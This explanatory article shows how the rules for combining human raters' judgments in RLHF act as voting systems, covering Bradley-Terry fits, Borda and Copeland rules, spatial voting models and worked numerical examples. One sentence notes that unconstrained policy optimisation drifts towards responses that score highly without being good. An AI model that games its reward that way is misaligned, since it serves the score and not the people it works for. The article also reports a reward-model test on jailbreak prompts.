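# How the Rule for Combining Raters' Judgments Shapes a Trained Model

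## Training feedback as a vote

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It is first trained on large amounts of text, mostly from the internet. After this, it tends to continue the text of a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and others have used it since.

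The people who make these comparisons are called raters, and they disagree. One might find an answer on immigration balanced while another finds it evasive. The finished model should still have one way of responding to a given question, so training must include a procedure, called an aggregation rule, that turns many people's judgments into a single target. Elections pose the same problem, and researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, have worked on it since the French mathematicians Borda and Condorcet wrote about voting in the 1780s.

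### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect raters' comparisons of answers and fit a second model to them. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

In a typical comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two responses side by side and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no tie, but still reduced each mark to a simple preference for one response before training. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to recognise a good answer than to write one or define one in general terms. However, a comparison records only which of the two responses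 the rater thought was better, and both may be wrong.

The second model is the reward model, which gives each response a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. To get from comparisons to scores they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

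P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(z) means the number e raised to the power z. The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize a loss. The loss is the sum, over all comparisons in the data, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's actual choice. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and no other data affect the two scores. The loss is smallest when the formula gives A a 60% chance of being preferred, which puts A's score ahead of B's by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

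The same lead of 0.41 would result if all 100 raters had identical tastes and each wavered, picking A six times in ten, or if 60 firmly wanted A and 40 firmly wanted B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the standard method implicitly assumes the first case, in which raters are interchangeable and conflicting answers are noisy readings of one shared truth.

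In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this stage, and treat it as a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well. Left to run freely, this process drifts into responses that score highly without being good, since the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

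average score − β × (distance between the policy and the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The number β controls the strength of the penalty, but conventions differ. In the form above, which Lambert uses, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but Halpern and colleagues divide by β, so a larger value lets the policy move further away.

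Many pipelines depart from this recipe. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, though it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Some developers replace part of the human feedback with the judgments of another AI model, which may follow a written list of principles that people have to agree on. Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is not public. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that pass an automatic check, which makes raters' opinions matter less, but no such check exists for tone, caution, contested questions or matters of taste.

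### Disagreement, and the proposal to treat it as voting

Raters often disagree. In MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. They used a five-point scale, so not all of these disagreements are between opposite preferences, but the rate is still too high to assume that qualified people converge on one answer.

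Some of the disagreement is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use remembered information about a person, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response only 68.0% of the time. This is a small sample on one specialised task, but a rater who changes their choice on nearly a third of the pairs will also disagree with a colleague on many of them, even where the two share the same values. Developers can reduce this noise by collecting more judgments, but more data will only measure real differences in what people want more precisely, not reduce them.

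Two papers in 2024 made the case for treating that remaining difference as a voting problem. In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that fitting one reward model to judgments from diverse people already combines their preferences, but in an opaque way. They wanted developers to draw on social choice theory to decide whom to ask, in what form, and how to merge the answers. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) split reward modelling into the problem of extending known preferences to new responses and the problem of deciding how to combine the preferences of people who differ. They wrote that research on RLHF had dealt almost exclusively with the first.

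Neither paper tested the idea on a trained model, and both built on earlier work. Dai and Fleisig credit work from 2023 that applied voting criteria to RLHF and linked RLHF's usual loss to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by how often raters prefer it to the others. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) makes a sharper claim. It describes RLHF as a form of voting in which the loss function defines the rule, so changing the loss changes the voting system.

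### Raters as points on a line

To tell whether a rule favours middling or extreme responses, we can borrow the spatial model that political scientists have used for decades. It represents voters and candidates as points in a space and assumes that each voter prefers candidates closer to their ideal point, the position they like best. The psychologist Clyde Coombs developed the same idea for people ranking any set of options, and *PAL* (2024) applied it to reward learning, with raters who judge responses by their distance from an unknown ideal point. An axis of this space could represent how cautious a response is, how long it is, or how far it leans to one side of a political dispute.

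The evidence for this picture comes mostly from elections. When Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared twelve models of voter behaviour in 2012, the spatial model came closest to real ranked ballots from three-candidate contests. But one dimension is often too few. A study of German voters needed at least four to place all the parties. Whether raters of chatbot answers line up along any axis is a separate empirical question. The single line used here is a simplification that makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

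Even on a line, "the middle" is ambiguous. Put five raters at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9.

- The mean is 3, their sum divided by five. It makes the total of the squared distances to the raters as small as possible.
- The median is 2, with two raters on either side. It minimises the total of the plain distances.
- The minimax centre is 4.5, halfway between the two outermost raters. It minimises the distance to whichever rater is farthest away.

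One outlying rater accounts for the whole difference. If that person moved from 9 to 4, all three centres would fall on 2. "The middle position" is therefore an ambiguous goal for a developer to set for a model, at least where opinion is lopsided.

A slightly larger example helps to compare rules. The axis runs from 0 to 10 and has 100 imaginary raters on it, with 45 at 1, 15 at 4.9 and 40 at 9. The model could give three responses, at 1, 5 and 9. Each rater always prefers the nearer of any two responses.

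| Raters | Ideal point | Distance to response at 1 | Distance to response at 5 | Distance to response at 9 | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1, then 5, then 9 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 5, then 1, then 9 |
| 40 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 9, then 5, then 1 |

The small group is at 4.9 because raters at exactly 5 would be indifferent between the two outer responses, and ties would complicate every count. Real raters would hesitate over such a small difference. If each rater's private score for a response were minus its distance from the rater, the Bradley-Terry formula would have the small group choose 1 over 9 only 55% of the time. The example leaves out that noise to isolate the effect of the rule. The raters' positions have a mean of 4.785, a median of 4.9 and a minimax centre of 5, so the three centres almost coincide here, although only 15 of the 100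 raters are near them.

### Majorities, cycles and Arrow's theorem

The most natural way to pick a winner from such a table is to compare the responses two at a time. A response that a majority of raters prefers to every other response is called the Condorcet winner. Many people would say that this response should win, if there is one.

There may be no option that beats each of the others by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the classic case, in which three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every option loses to another, so the majority preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is coherent.

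The circle above provably cannot occur when responses and raters lie on a single line and each rater prefers nearer responses. It requires each option to come last for some rater, but if three responses sit at 1, 5 and 9, no rater on the line is farthest from the middle one. Distance therefore permits only four of the six conceivable rankings. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements*, a mathematical study of Coombs's model, shows that people on a line can produce m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings of m options in general position. For ten options, that is 46 rankings out of more than 3.6 million. Duncan Black's median voter theorem also identifies the Condorcet winner as the median rater's favorite response. In two or more dimensions, three raters spread around a triangle of responses can reproduce the circle exactly.

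In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet all four of a set of conditions that each look reasonable. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result.

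The choice among imperfect rules can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues show this with 23 imaginary voters, whose ballots produce a different winner under each of three rules. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, puts C first with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method discards the narrowest majority, A's one-vote lead over B, and B wins. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, treats the choice of method as a value judgment.

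### Where training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig compare elections with feedback on language models. Most of the other differences they describe arise because an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses to a prompt, and people can write an unlimited number of prompts.

Raters see very little of what they are, in effect, voting on. Textbook voters rank every candidate, whereas a rater compares only a few pairs, and different raters may not see the same ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retained 821 judgments from 87 participants, an average of fewer than ten each. Raters also may not resemble the people who will use the model, whereas an electorate is by definition the group entitled to decide.

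Reward modelling also differs from an election in what it must produce. An election produces a winner or a short list of winners, while reward modelling must produce a function that can score any response, including responses no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues identify three such generalizations: from the responses in the data to new ones, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. Because one set of parameters produces all the scores, judgments about one response also change the scores of others.

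Results from voting theory therefore need to be applied to training with care. A theorem about complete ballots holds exactly only for idealised training, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response that can be adjusted freely. Some election criteria have no clear counterpart in training. For example, requiring that a rule never produce a tie means little when the aim is to score every conceivable response. Dai and Fleisig also consider strategic voting less of a concern in training, because there are so many possible responses and the outcome is a set of scores rather than a single winner.

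Finally, people interact with the policy rather than the reward model. The policy is produced by a further round of optimisation that starts from a particular model and stops at a particular distance from it. Halpern and colleagues warn that even if a reward model combines judgments in a way that satisfies every property its designers asked for, the policy trained on it may lack those properties.

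## Identify the voting rule a pipeline already uses

Developers rarely state their aggregation rule, so an outsider has to work it out from how they handled the judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the rule to the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function. Five questions are usually enough to identify it.

1. What did each rater record? It may be a choice between two responses, a ranking or a number. Developers usually break a ranking into pairs, so it counts as a set of choices.
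2. What can the reward model see? If it receives nothing that identifies the rater, the rater's group or the instructions the rater followed, it has to combine judgments across all of them.
3. Did the developer merge judgments before fitting? When several people judge the same pair, the developer may keep every vote, keep only the majority's choice, or drop the pairs on which people split.
4. Which loss did the developer use?
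5. How often did raters compare each pair?

The answers to the first, third and fourth questions lead to these common cases.

| What raters record | Merging before the fit | Loss | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between pairs | None | Bradley-Terry | Borda count |
| Choices between pairs | One majority label per pair | Bradley-Terry | Copeland rule |
| Numerical ratings | None | Squared error | Highest average rating |

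Each row of the table rests on a theorem, so it is exact only for idealised training. The table also applies to direct preference optimization because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, that method still has no theory of whose preferences count.

### Why a Bradley-Terry fit counts Borda points

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists the rule behind RLHF as resembling the Borda count. The two match exactly under ideal conditions. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF.

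Take one prompt, and suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often. Let p(a,b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b, let r(a) be the score of a, and write σ for the logistic function. The pair a and b contributes this much to the loss:

−p(a,b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b,a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

As r(a) increases, the contribution changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a,b), which is a's predicted share minus its actual share.

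Step 2. At the lowest point of the total loss, these rates must cancel for every response. Adding over all the opponents c of a gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a,c)

The right-hand side is a's Borda points per rater. The fit therefore matches each response's total support from the raters, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

Step 3. Let F(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c, this time including a itself. Comparing a with itself adds σ(0), or one half, so F(r(a)) equals a's Borda points per rater plus one half. F is the same function for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has more Borda points.

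The loss sometimes has no minimum. If every rater prefers one response to all the others, raising that response's score always lowers the loss, so the score grows without limit. Adding a small penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores, gives the loss a unique minimum. The penalty adds λt to F, which still increases with t, so the ranking result holds.

In the example with 45 raters at 1, 15 at 4.9 and 40 at 9, the response at 5 beats the response at 1 by 55 votes to 45. It beats the response at 9 by 60 to 40, and the response at 1 also beats the response at 9 by 60 to 40. Adding each response's votes gives

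- 45 + 60 = 105 points for the response at 1,
- 55 + 60 = 115 points for the response at 5,
- 40 + 40 = 80 points for the response at 9.

We can approximate the scores by hand because σ(x) is close to 1/2 + x/4 when x, the difference between two scores, is small. Since only differences matter, we can let the three scores sum to zero. The equation in step 2 then becomes approximately 1 + (3/4)r(a) = points per rater, and solving it for each response gives the fourth column below. The last column comes from solving the full equations numerically.

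| Response | Borda points | Points per rater | Approximate score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 1.05 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 115 | 1.15 | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| 9 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.267 | −0.271 |

With these scores, the model predicts that 53.4% of raters prefer 5 to 1, 61.6% prefer 5 to 9, and 58.4% prefer 1 to 9. The true figures are 55%, 60%, and 60%. Each prediction is slightly off, but 53.4 and 61.6 add up to 115, the Borda points of the response at 5.

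### Majority labels and numerical ratings

A developer with several judgments for each pair may keep only the majority's choice and fit the reward model to those choices. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fit then follows the Copeland rule. The proof is the same as the one above, except that every share p(a,c) is now 1 or 0, so adding up a response's shares counts the contests it wins. In the running example, the response at 5 wins two contests, the response at 1 wins one, and the response at 9 wins none.

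This argument has a gap whenever a Condorcet winner exists. That response wins all its contests, so the equation in step 2 requires predicted shares of exactly 1, which no finite scores can produce. Penalising large scores fixes this, because the penalised proof also holds when the shares are 0 or 1.

If the developer instead trains the model to predict numerical ratings with the smallest squared error, the best score for each response is the mean of its ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for utilities, the numbers that measure how much a person values each response. Averaging real ratings gives average utility only if raters use the scale in the same way, so that one person's 4 represents the same utility as another's.

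If each rater's utility in the running example is minus the distance to the response, the average utilities are −3.785 for the response at 1, −3.415 for 5 and −4.215 for 9, which gives the same order as the other two rules. We need a different example to make the rules disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed one for a proof, shown here with 100 raters and responses A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
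|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to each of 60 raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to each of 30 raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to each of 10 raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Borda points | 120 | 130 | 50 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Borda count ranks B first, even though a majority prefers A to B and A has more than twice B's average utility. B leads because 90 raters prefer it to C, each by a single unit. The 60 raters who prefer A to B do so by seven units, but each of those preferences counts the same as a preference for B over C. In effect, Borda count replaces a rater's utility for a response with the share of other responses that the rater ranks below it.

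Whether Borda count's disregard for the strength of preferences is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The information matters a great deal to a few people and slightly annoys the rest, so Borda count ranks answers that include it lower even though their average utility is higher. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

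A developer who has only comparisons cannot just switch to maximising average utility. Suppose all raters value response A at 0, while half value B at 3 and the other half value it at −1. B has the higher average, at 1. Now change B's values to 1 and −3, which lowers its average to −1. The raters still split evenly between A and B, so no method that uses only their choices can tell the two cases apart. Halpern and colleagues report that the problem remains when raters choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

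The Borda and average-utility rankings agree if disagreement follows the same random pattern for every response. That assumption fails when some responses are divisive and others are not. Recording which type of user made each judgment helps. However, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons and reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the models' scores.

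The Borda result also depends on how often raters compare each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry loss weights the error on each pair by the frequency of that comparison. In the table above, A wins against B, so A overtakes B in the fit once raters compare those two more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, even if no rater's preferences change. Near-duplicate responses can also shift the result, because each copy adds another opponent.

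### Two experiments with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the standard the rater was told to apply. They tested the effect of hidden context first on synthetic preferences and then on a language model.

In the synthetic test, a response is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is that number. At 0.8 and above, a coin toss hidden from the model makes the utility either twice the number or zero. The average utility of every response therefore equals its number, so a rule that maximised average utility would choose 1.

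Borda count instead ranks responses just below 0.8 highest, with scores of almost 0.9. The response at 1 scores only 0.55, because it loses to everything below 0.8 on an unfavorable toss. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility. This supports the theorem in a one-dimensional setting with no human raters.

The language model experiment used HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers found that a reward model trained on both halves could select the standard based on the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Pooling the data therefore did not force the model to combine the two standards into one ranking.

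To create a real conflict, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original rater, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, so the labels were a noisy mixture of human and AI judgments.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, as a reward model on the helpfulness labels, on the harmlessness labels and on both. They tested each version on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. They also measured how often each version agreed with human choices on the original helpfulness test set.

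They compared these standard reward models with their own method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores. A cautious variant ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted distributions, which penalises responses that score badly under some hidden standard.

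| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

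Training on both standards produced a model that preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time, far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by the Borda count, under which a harmful response can still score well if it is very helpful. The figures fit this explanation, but other ways of averaging the two standards would also give a result between 3.7% and 52.4%. The synthetic test is better evidence for the Borda count specifically.

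The new method's advantage came entirely from the cautious ranking. Without it, both versions preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. The predicted ranges were useful for detecting a conflict, however. In the mean-and-variance version, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the mixture. In the ten-value version, the share fell too, from 63% and 53% to 41%. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that the data contain conflicting standards, even without a record of who applied which.

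The researchers tested only reward models and did not go on to train a policy. The hidden conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different values.

### When each pair has only one label

The Borda result concerns the share of raters who prefer each response, but a developer who collects only one judgment per pair never observes that share. Xiao and colleagues base an objection on this. They prove that if exactly one rater judges each pair, a standard Bradley-Terry fit respects pairwise majorities and gives the Condorcet winner the top score. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many voting criteria.

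The theorem is correct, but with a single label per pair, its "majority" is one person. Every share is then 0 or 1, so Borda points equal contests won. The recorded winner depends on who happened to judge each pair, so it may not be the population's choice.

In the running example, suppose a randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs. The response at 5, the true Condorcet winner, wins both of its recorded contests with probability 0.55 × 0.60, or 33%. The response at 1 wins both of its contests 27% of the time, and the response at 9 does so 16% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the three scores tie. The fit follows the labels, but the labels single out the response that most raters prefer only a third of the time.

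A reward model also learns across prompts. If it is trained on many prompts where opinion splits this way, and treats them alike, the response at 5 wins an average of 1.15 of its two contests, the response at 1 wins 1.05 and the response at 9 wins 0.80. These averages equal the Borda points per rater calculated earlier, so the fitted model again gives the Borda ranking. The objection therefore holds for labels on one prompt but weakens as the model generalises across prompts.

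The same reasoning applies to majority labels from small panels. Among responses A, B and C in the earlier table, Borda count favours B and the Copeland rule favours A. If random panels of three raters label each pair by majority, B still leads, with an average of 1.32 contests won to A's 1.30. With panels of five, A leads by 1.37 to 1.31. A budget decision about how many raters judge each pair can therefore change which response comes first.

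Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of the cost of hiring more than one rater per pair. They recommend switching to majority labels if developers begin collecting several judgments per pair. Other researchers have designed loss functions to follow majorities more directly.

### What developers have published

Published accounts disagree on whether developers merge raters' judgments before fitting a model. Halpern and colleagues, citing works from 2020 to 2024, say that many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair and treat the minority's votes as noise, which gives the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues say that usually only one rater judges each pair. They cite OpenAI's 2022 account of its method, in which labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. One person's ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and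 the majority winner among them is that person's favourite.

Two descriptions from 2026 are also hard to reconcile. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as fitting a reward model to pooled judgments, which suggests the Borda count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which discusses data labelling more generally, says it is more common to give each item a single label, usually chosen by majority or plurality and sometimes with extra weight for raters who seem reliable. The alternative is a soft label, which keeps the proportions of the vote. Researchers use both kinds of label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains Llama-3 reward models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same public datasets, in effect comparing a Borda pipeline with a Copeland one.

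The choice of raters can matter even before their judgments are combined. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project fits the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they treated less than 75% agreement with their own labels as a reason to reject a rater. Anthropic's 2022 project did not filter raters by agreement and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

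Both projects could use the same loss and still apply different voting rules, because one of them removed dissenting raters first. Coyne thinks the raters' role should also determine how their votes are merged. A majority label suits designers who want raters to reproduce the designers' view, but it discards the minority votes a developer needs to estimate how opinion is distributed in a population. Coyne's examples come from work published between 2019 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of what laboratories do now.

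When an AI grader follows a written list of principles, as in constitutional AI, people have to settle their disagreements earlier, while they write the list. The later Bradley-Terry fit combines only the AI model's interpretations of that list. In the standard version, designers write the list, but Anthropic researchers have also tried a collective version in which a group of outsiders chooses the principles. Identifying the voting rule in such a pipeline therefore requires knowing both how the principles were chosen and how the reward model was trained.

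*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) relied on one grader, the model GPT-OSS-120B, to label 2,400 candidate responses to legal questions. Three other AI models then labelled the same responses as a check. Changing the judge left 91.7% of the preferences between pairs unchanged and reversed 1.2%. Agreement was weaker on whether answers were faithful, where the four judges scored 0.379 on Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The check suggests that another AI judge would have produced similar training data, but it doesn't test whether people would have voted the same way, since all four judges were language models.

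## Predict which position each rule selects

The same rule can favour a middling response in one case and a one-sided response in another, depending on where the raters stand and which responses compete. Researchers have worked out many such cases for elections, some by proof and some by simulation. Apart from one small test with an AI annotator, none of the work below examined a language model, so its predictions about trained models are hypotheses.

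### The median rater on a line

Duncan Black published the median voter theorem in 1948. As *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) states it, the response closest to the median rater is a Condorcet winner.

1. Let x be the response closest to the median rater, and let y be any response to the right of x. Raters to the left of the halfway point between x and y prefer x.
2. The median rater is closer to x than to y, and so stands to the left of the halfway point.
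3. Everyone to the left of the median rater also prefers x. If the number of raters is odd, these people and the median rater form a majority, so x beats y. The mirror image of this argument covers any y to the left of x.

With an even number of raters, there are two in the middle, and the proof still works if both are closer to x than to y. In the running example, with 45 raters at 1, 15 at 4.9 and 40 at 9, both middle raters are at 4.9, so the response at 5 wins. Distance from the centre doesn't affect this result, so if the 40 raters at 9 moved to 900, the response at 5 would still win with the same votes.

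### Eight rules and two groups of raters

The table below applies eight rules to the running example and to a version in which six raters move from 4.9 to 1, leaving 51 raters at 1, nine at 4.9 and 40 at 9. Each cell gives the figures for the responses at 1, 5 and 9, in that order, followed by the winner in bold.

| Rule | What it compares | 45 / 15 / 40 | 51 / 9 / 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 45, 15, 40: **1** | 51, 9, 40: **1** |
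| Instant runoff | Votes after eliminating the weakest | 60, out, 40: **1** | 51, 9, 40: **1** |
| Copeland (Condorcet winner) | Most contests won | 1, 2, 0: **5** | 2, 1, 0: **1** |
| Borda count | Most points | 105, 115, 80: **5** | 111, 109, 80: **1** |
| Average score | Smallest average distance | 3.79, 3.42, 4.22: **5** | 3.55, 3.65, 4.45: **1** |
| Least squared distance | Smallest average squared distance | 27.9, 13.6, 31.3: **5** | 27.0, 14.6, 34.2: **5** |
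| Antiplurality | Fewest last places | 40, 0, 60: **5** | 40, 0, 60: **5** |
| Max-min | Smallest distance to the farthest rater | 8, 4, 8: **5** | 8, 4, 8: **5** |

Plurality counts only first places, and few raters rank the response at 5 first. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and transfers each of its votes to that rater's next choice. In the first group, it eliminates the response at 5 first, and all 15 of its votes go to the response at 1. In the second group, the response at 1 has a majority from the start.

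When the six raters move, the median rater also moves to 1, so by Black's theorem the response at 1 is the Condorcet winner. The Borda winner also changes, because the response at 1 takes six votes from the response at 5 and neither response's margin over 9 changes.

The average score changes because the median minimises total absolute distance. Replacing the response at 1 with the one at 5 adds four units of distance for each of the 51 raters at 1, or 204 in total, but reduces the total for the other raters by only 194.

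Squaring the distances reverses that comparison. The same replacement now increases the squared distance by only 16 for each rater at 1 and reduces it by 48 for each rater at 9. Even if all 60 other raters stood at 1, the 40 at 9 would outweigh them. A developer who averages numerical ratings therefore needs to know whether raters' dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance or faster, because the two assumptions select different positions here.

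Antiplurality stays at 5 because the middle response is never the farthest one from any rater on the line. Max-min considers only the worst-off raters, so the number of raters in each camp does not affect it. It would still choose 5 with 99 raters at 1 and one at 9.

### Why majority winners disappear in two dimensions

Responses usually differ in several ways at once, such as caution and length. When responses are placed on a plane, with one axis for each of two such qualities, there is often no counterpart to the median rater. If more than half of the raters lie on one side of some straight line through a proposed response, a response slightly closer to them would win a majority. An unbeatable response therefore needs every line through it to have no more than half of the raters on either side.

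Charles Plott worked out in 1967 what an unbeatable position requires. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, gives the condition for an odd number of voters with different ideal points. The position must be some voter's ideal point, and the other voters' ideal points must pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. Almost no electorate meets this condition, and a tiny change in preferences can make one that does fail it.

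Three raters at the corners of a triangle show what happens without it. In this table, each response beats the one above it by two votes to one.

| Response | Distance to rater at (0, 0) | Distance to rater at (4, 0) | Distance to rater at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 |

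After three majority votes, the raters have arrived at a response that they all like less than the one they started with. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no majority winner exists, a suitable series of votes can lead from any position to any other, as *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) explains.

A Bradley-Terry fit scores a fixed set of responses and always produces a ranking, whereas McKelvey's theorem concerns a series of votes. The theorem still matters for training because it means that majority preference may not single out any position. The choice of which responses to compare can then determine the outcome. Repeated rounds of retraining more closely resemble McKelvey's series of votes.

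The instability also has limits. In *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, Miller and Godfrey (2008) describe how the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half, is expected to shrink towards a point as the number of voters grows, if they are drawn at random from a distribution with a true centre. Majority preference then behaves almost as if there were a median voter.

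Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, instead raised the majority needed to replace a position. Under their conditions, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite, in any number of dimensions. One condition is that opinion has a single peak. Two separate camps of unequal size meet neither theorem's conditions.

### Noisy choices and the pull of the mean

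Everything so far assumes that people always choose the nearer option. In *Equilibrium in spatial voting*, Hinich (1977) called the median voter result an artifact. If voters choose with some randomness, candidates may do better at the mean.

Suppose two candidates stand at x and y, and a voter with ideal point v values a candidate at x at −k(x − v)². With logistic noise, the voter chooses x with probability

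σ(k(y − v)² − k(x − v)²)

where σ is the logistic function and a larger k means less noise. Start both candidates at the same place, so that each voter is equally likely to choose either. If the first candidate takes a small step to the right, the chance of winning a voter at v changes by about k(v − x)/2 times the length of the step. Adding this up over all voters gives a gain if the mean ideal point lies to the right and a loss if it lies to the left. Only at the mean does neither direction offer a gain.

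This result comes from noise and squared distance together. Noise makes strong preferences count for more than weak ones, and squared distance gives the strongest preferences to the voters farthest away. If a candidate's value falls with plain distance instead, then even with noise, every voter to the right of both candidates contributes the same gain and every voter to the left the same loss, so the two sides balance at the median.

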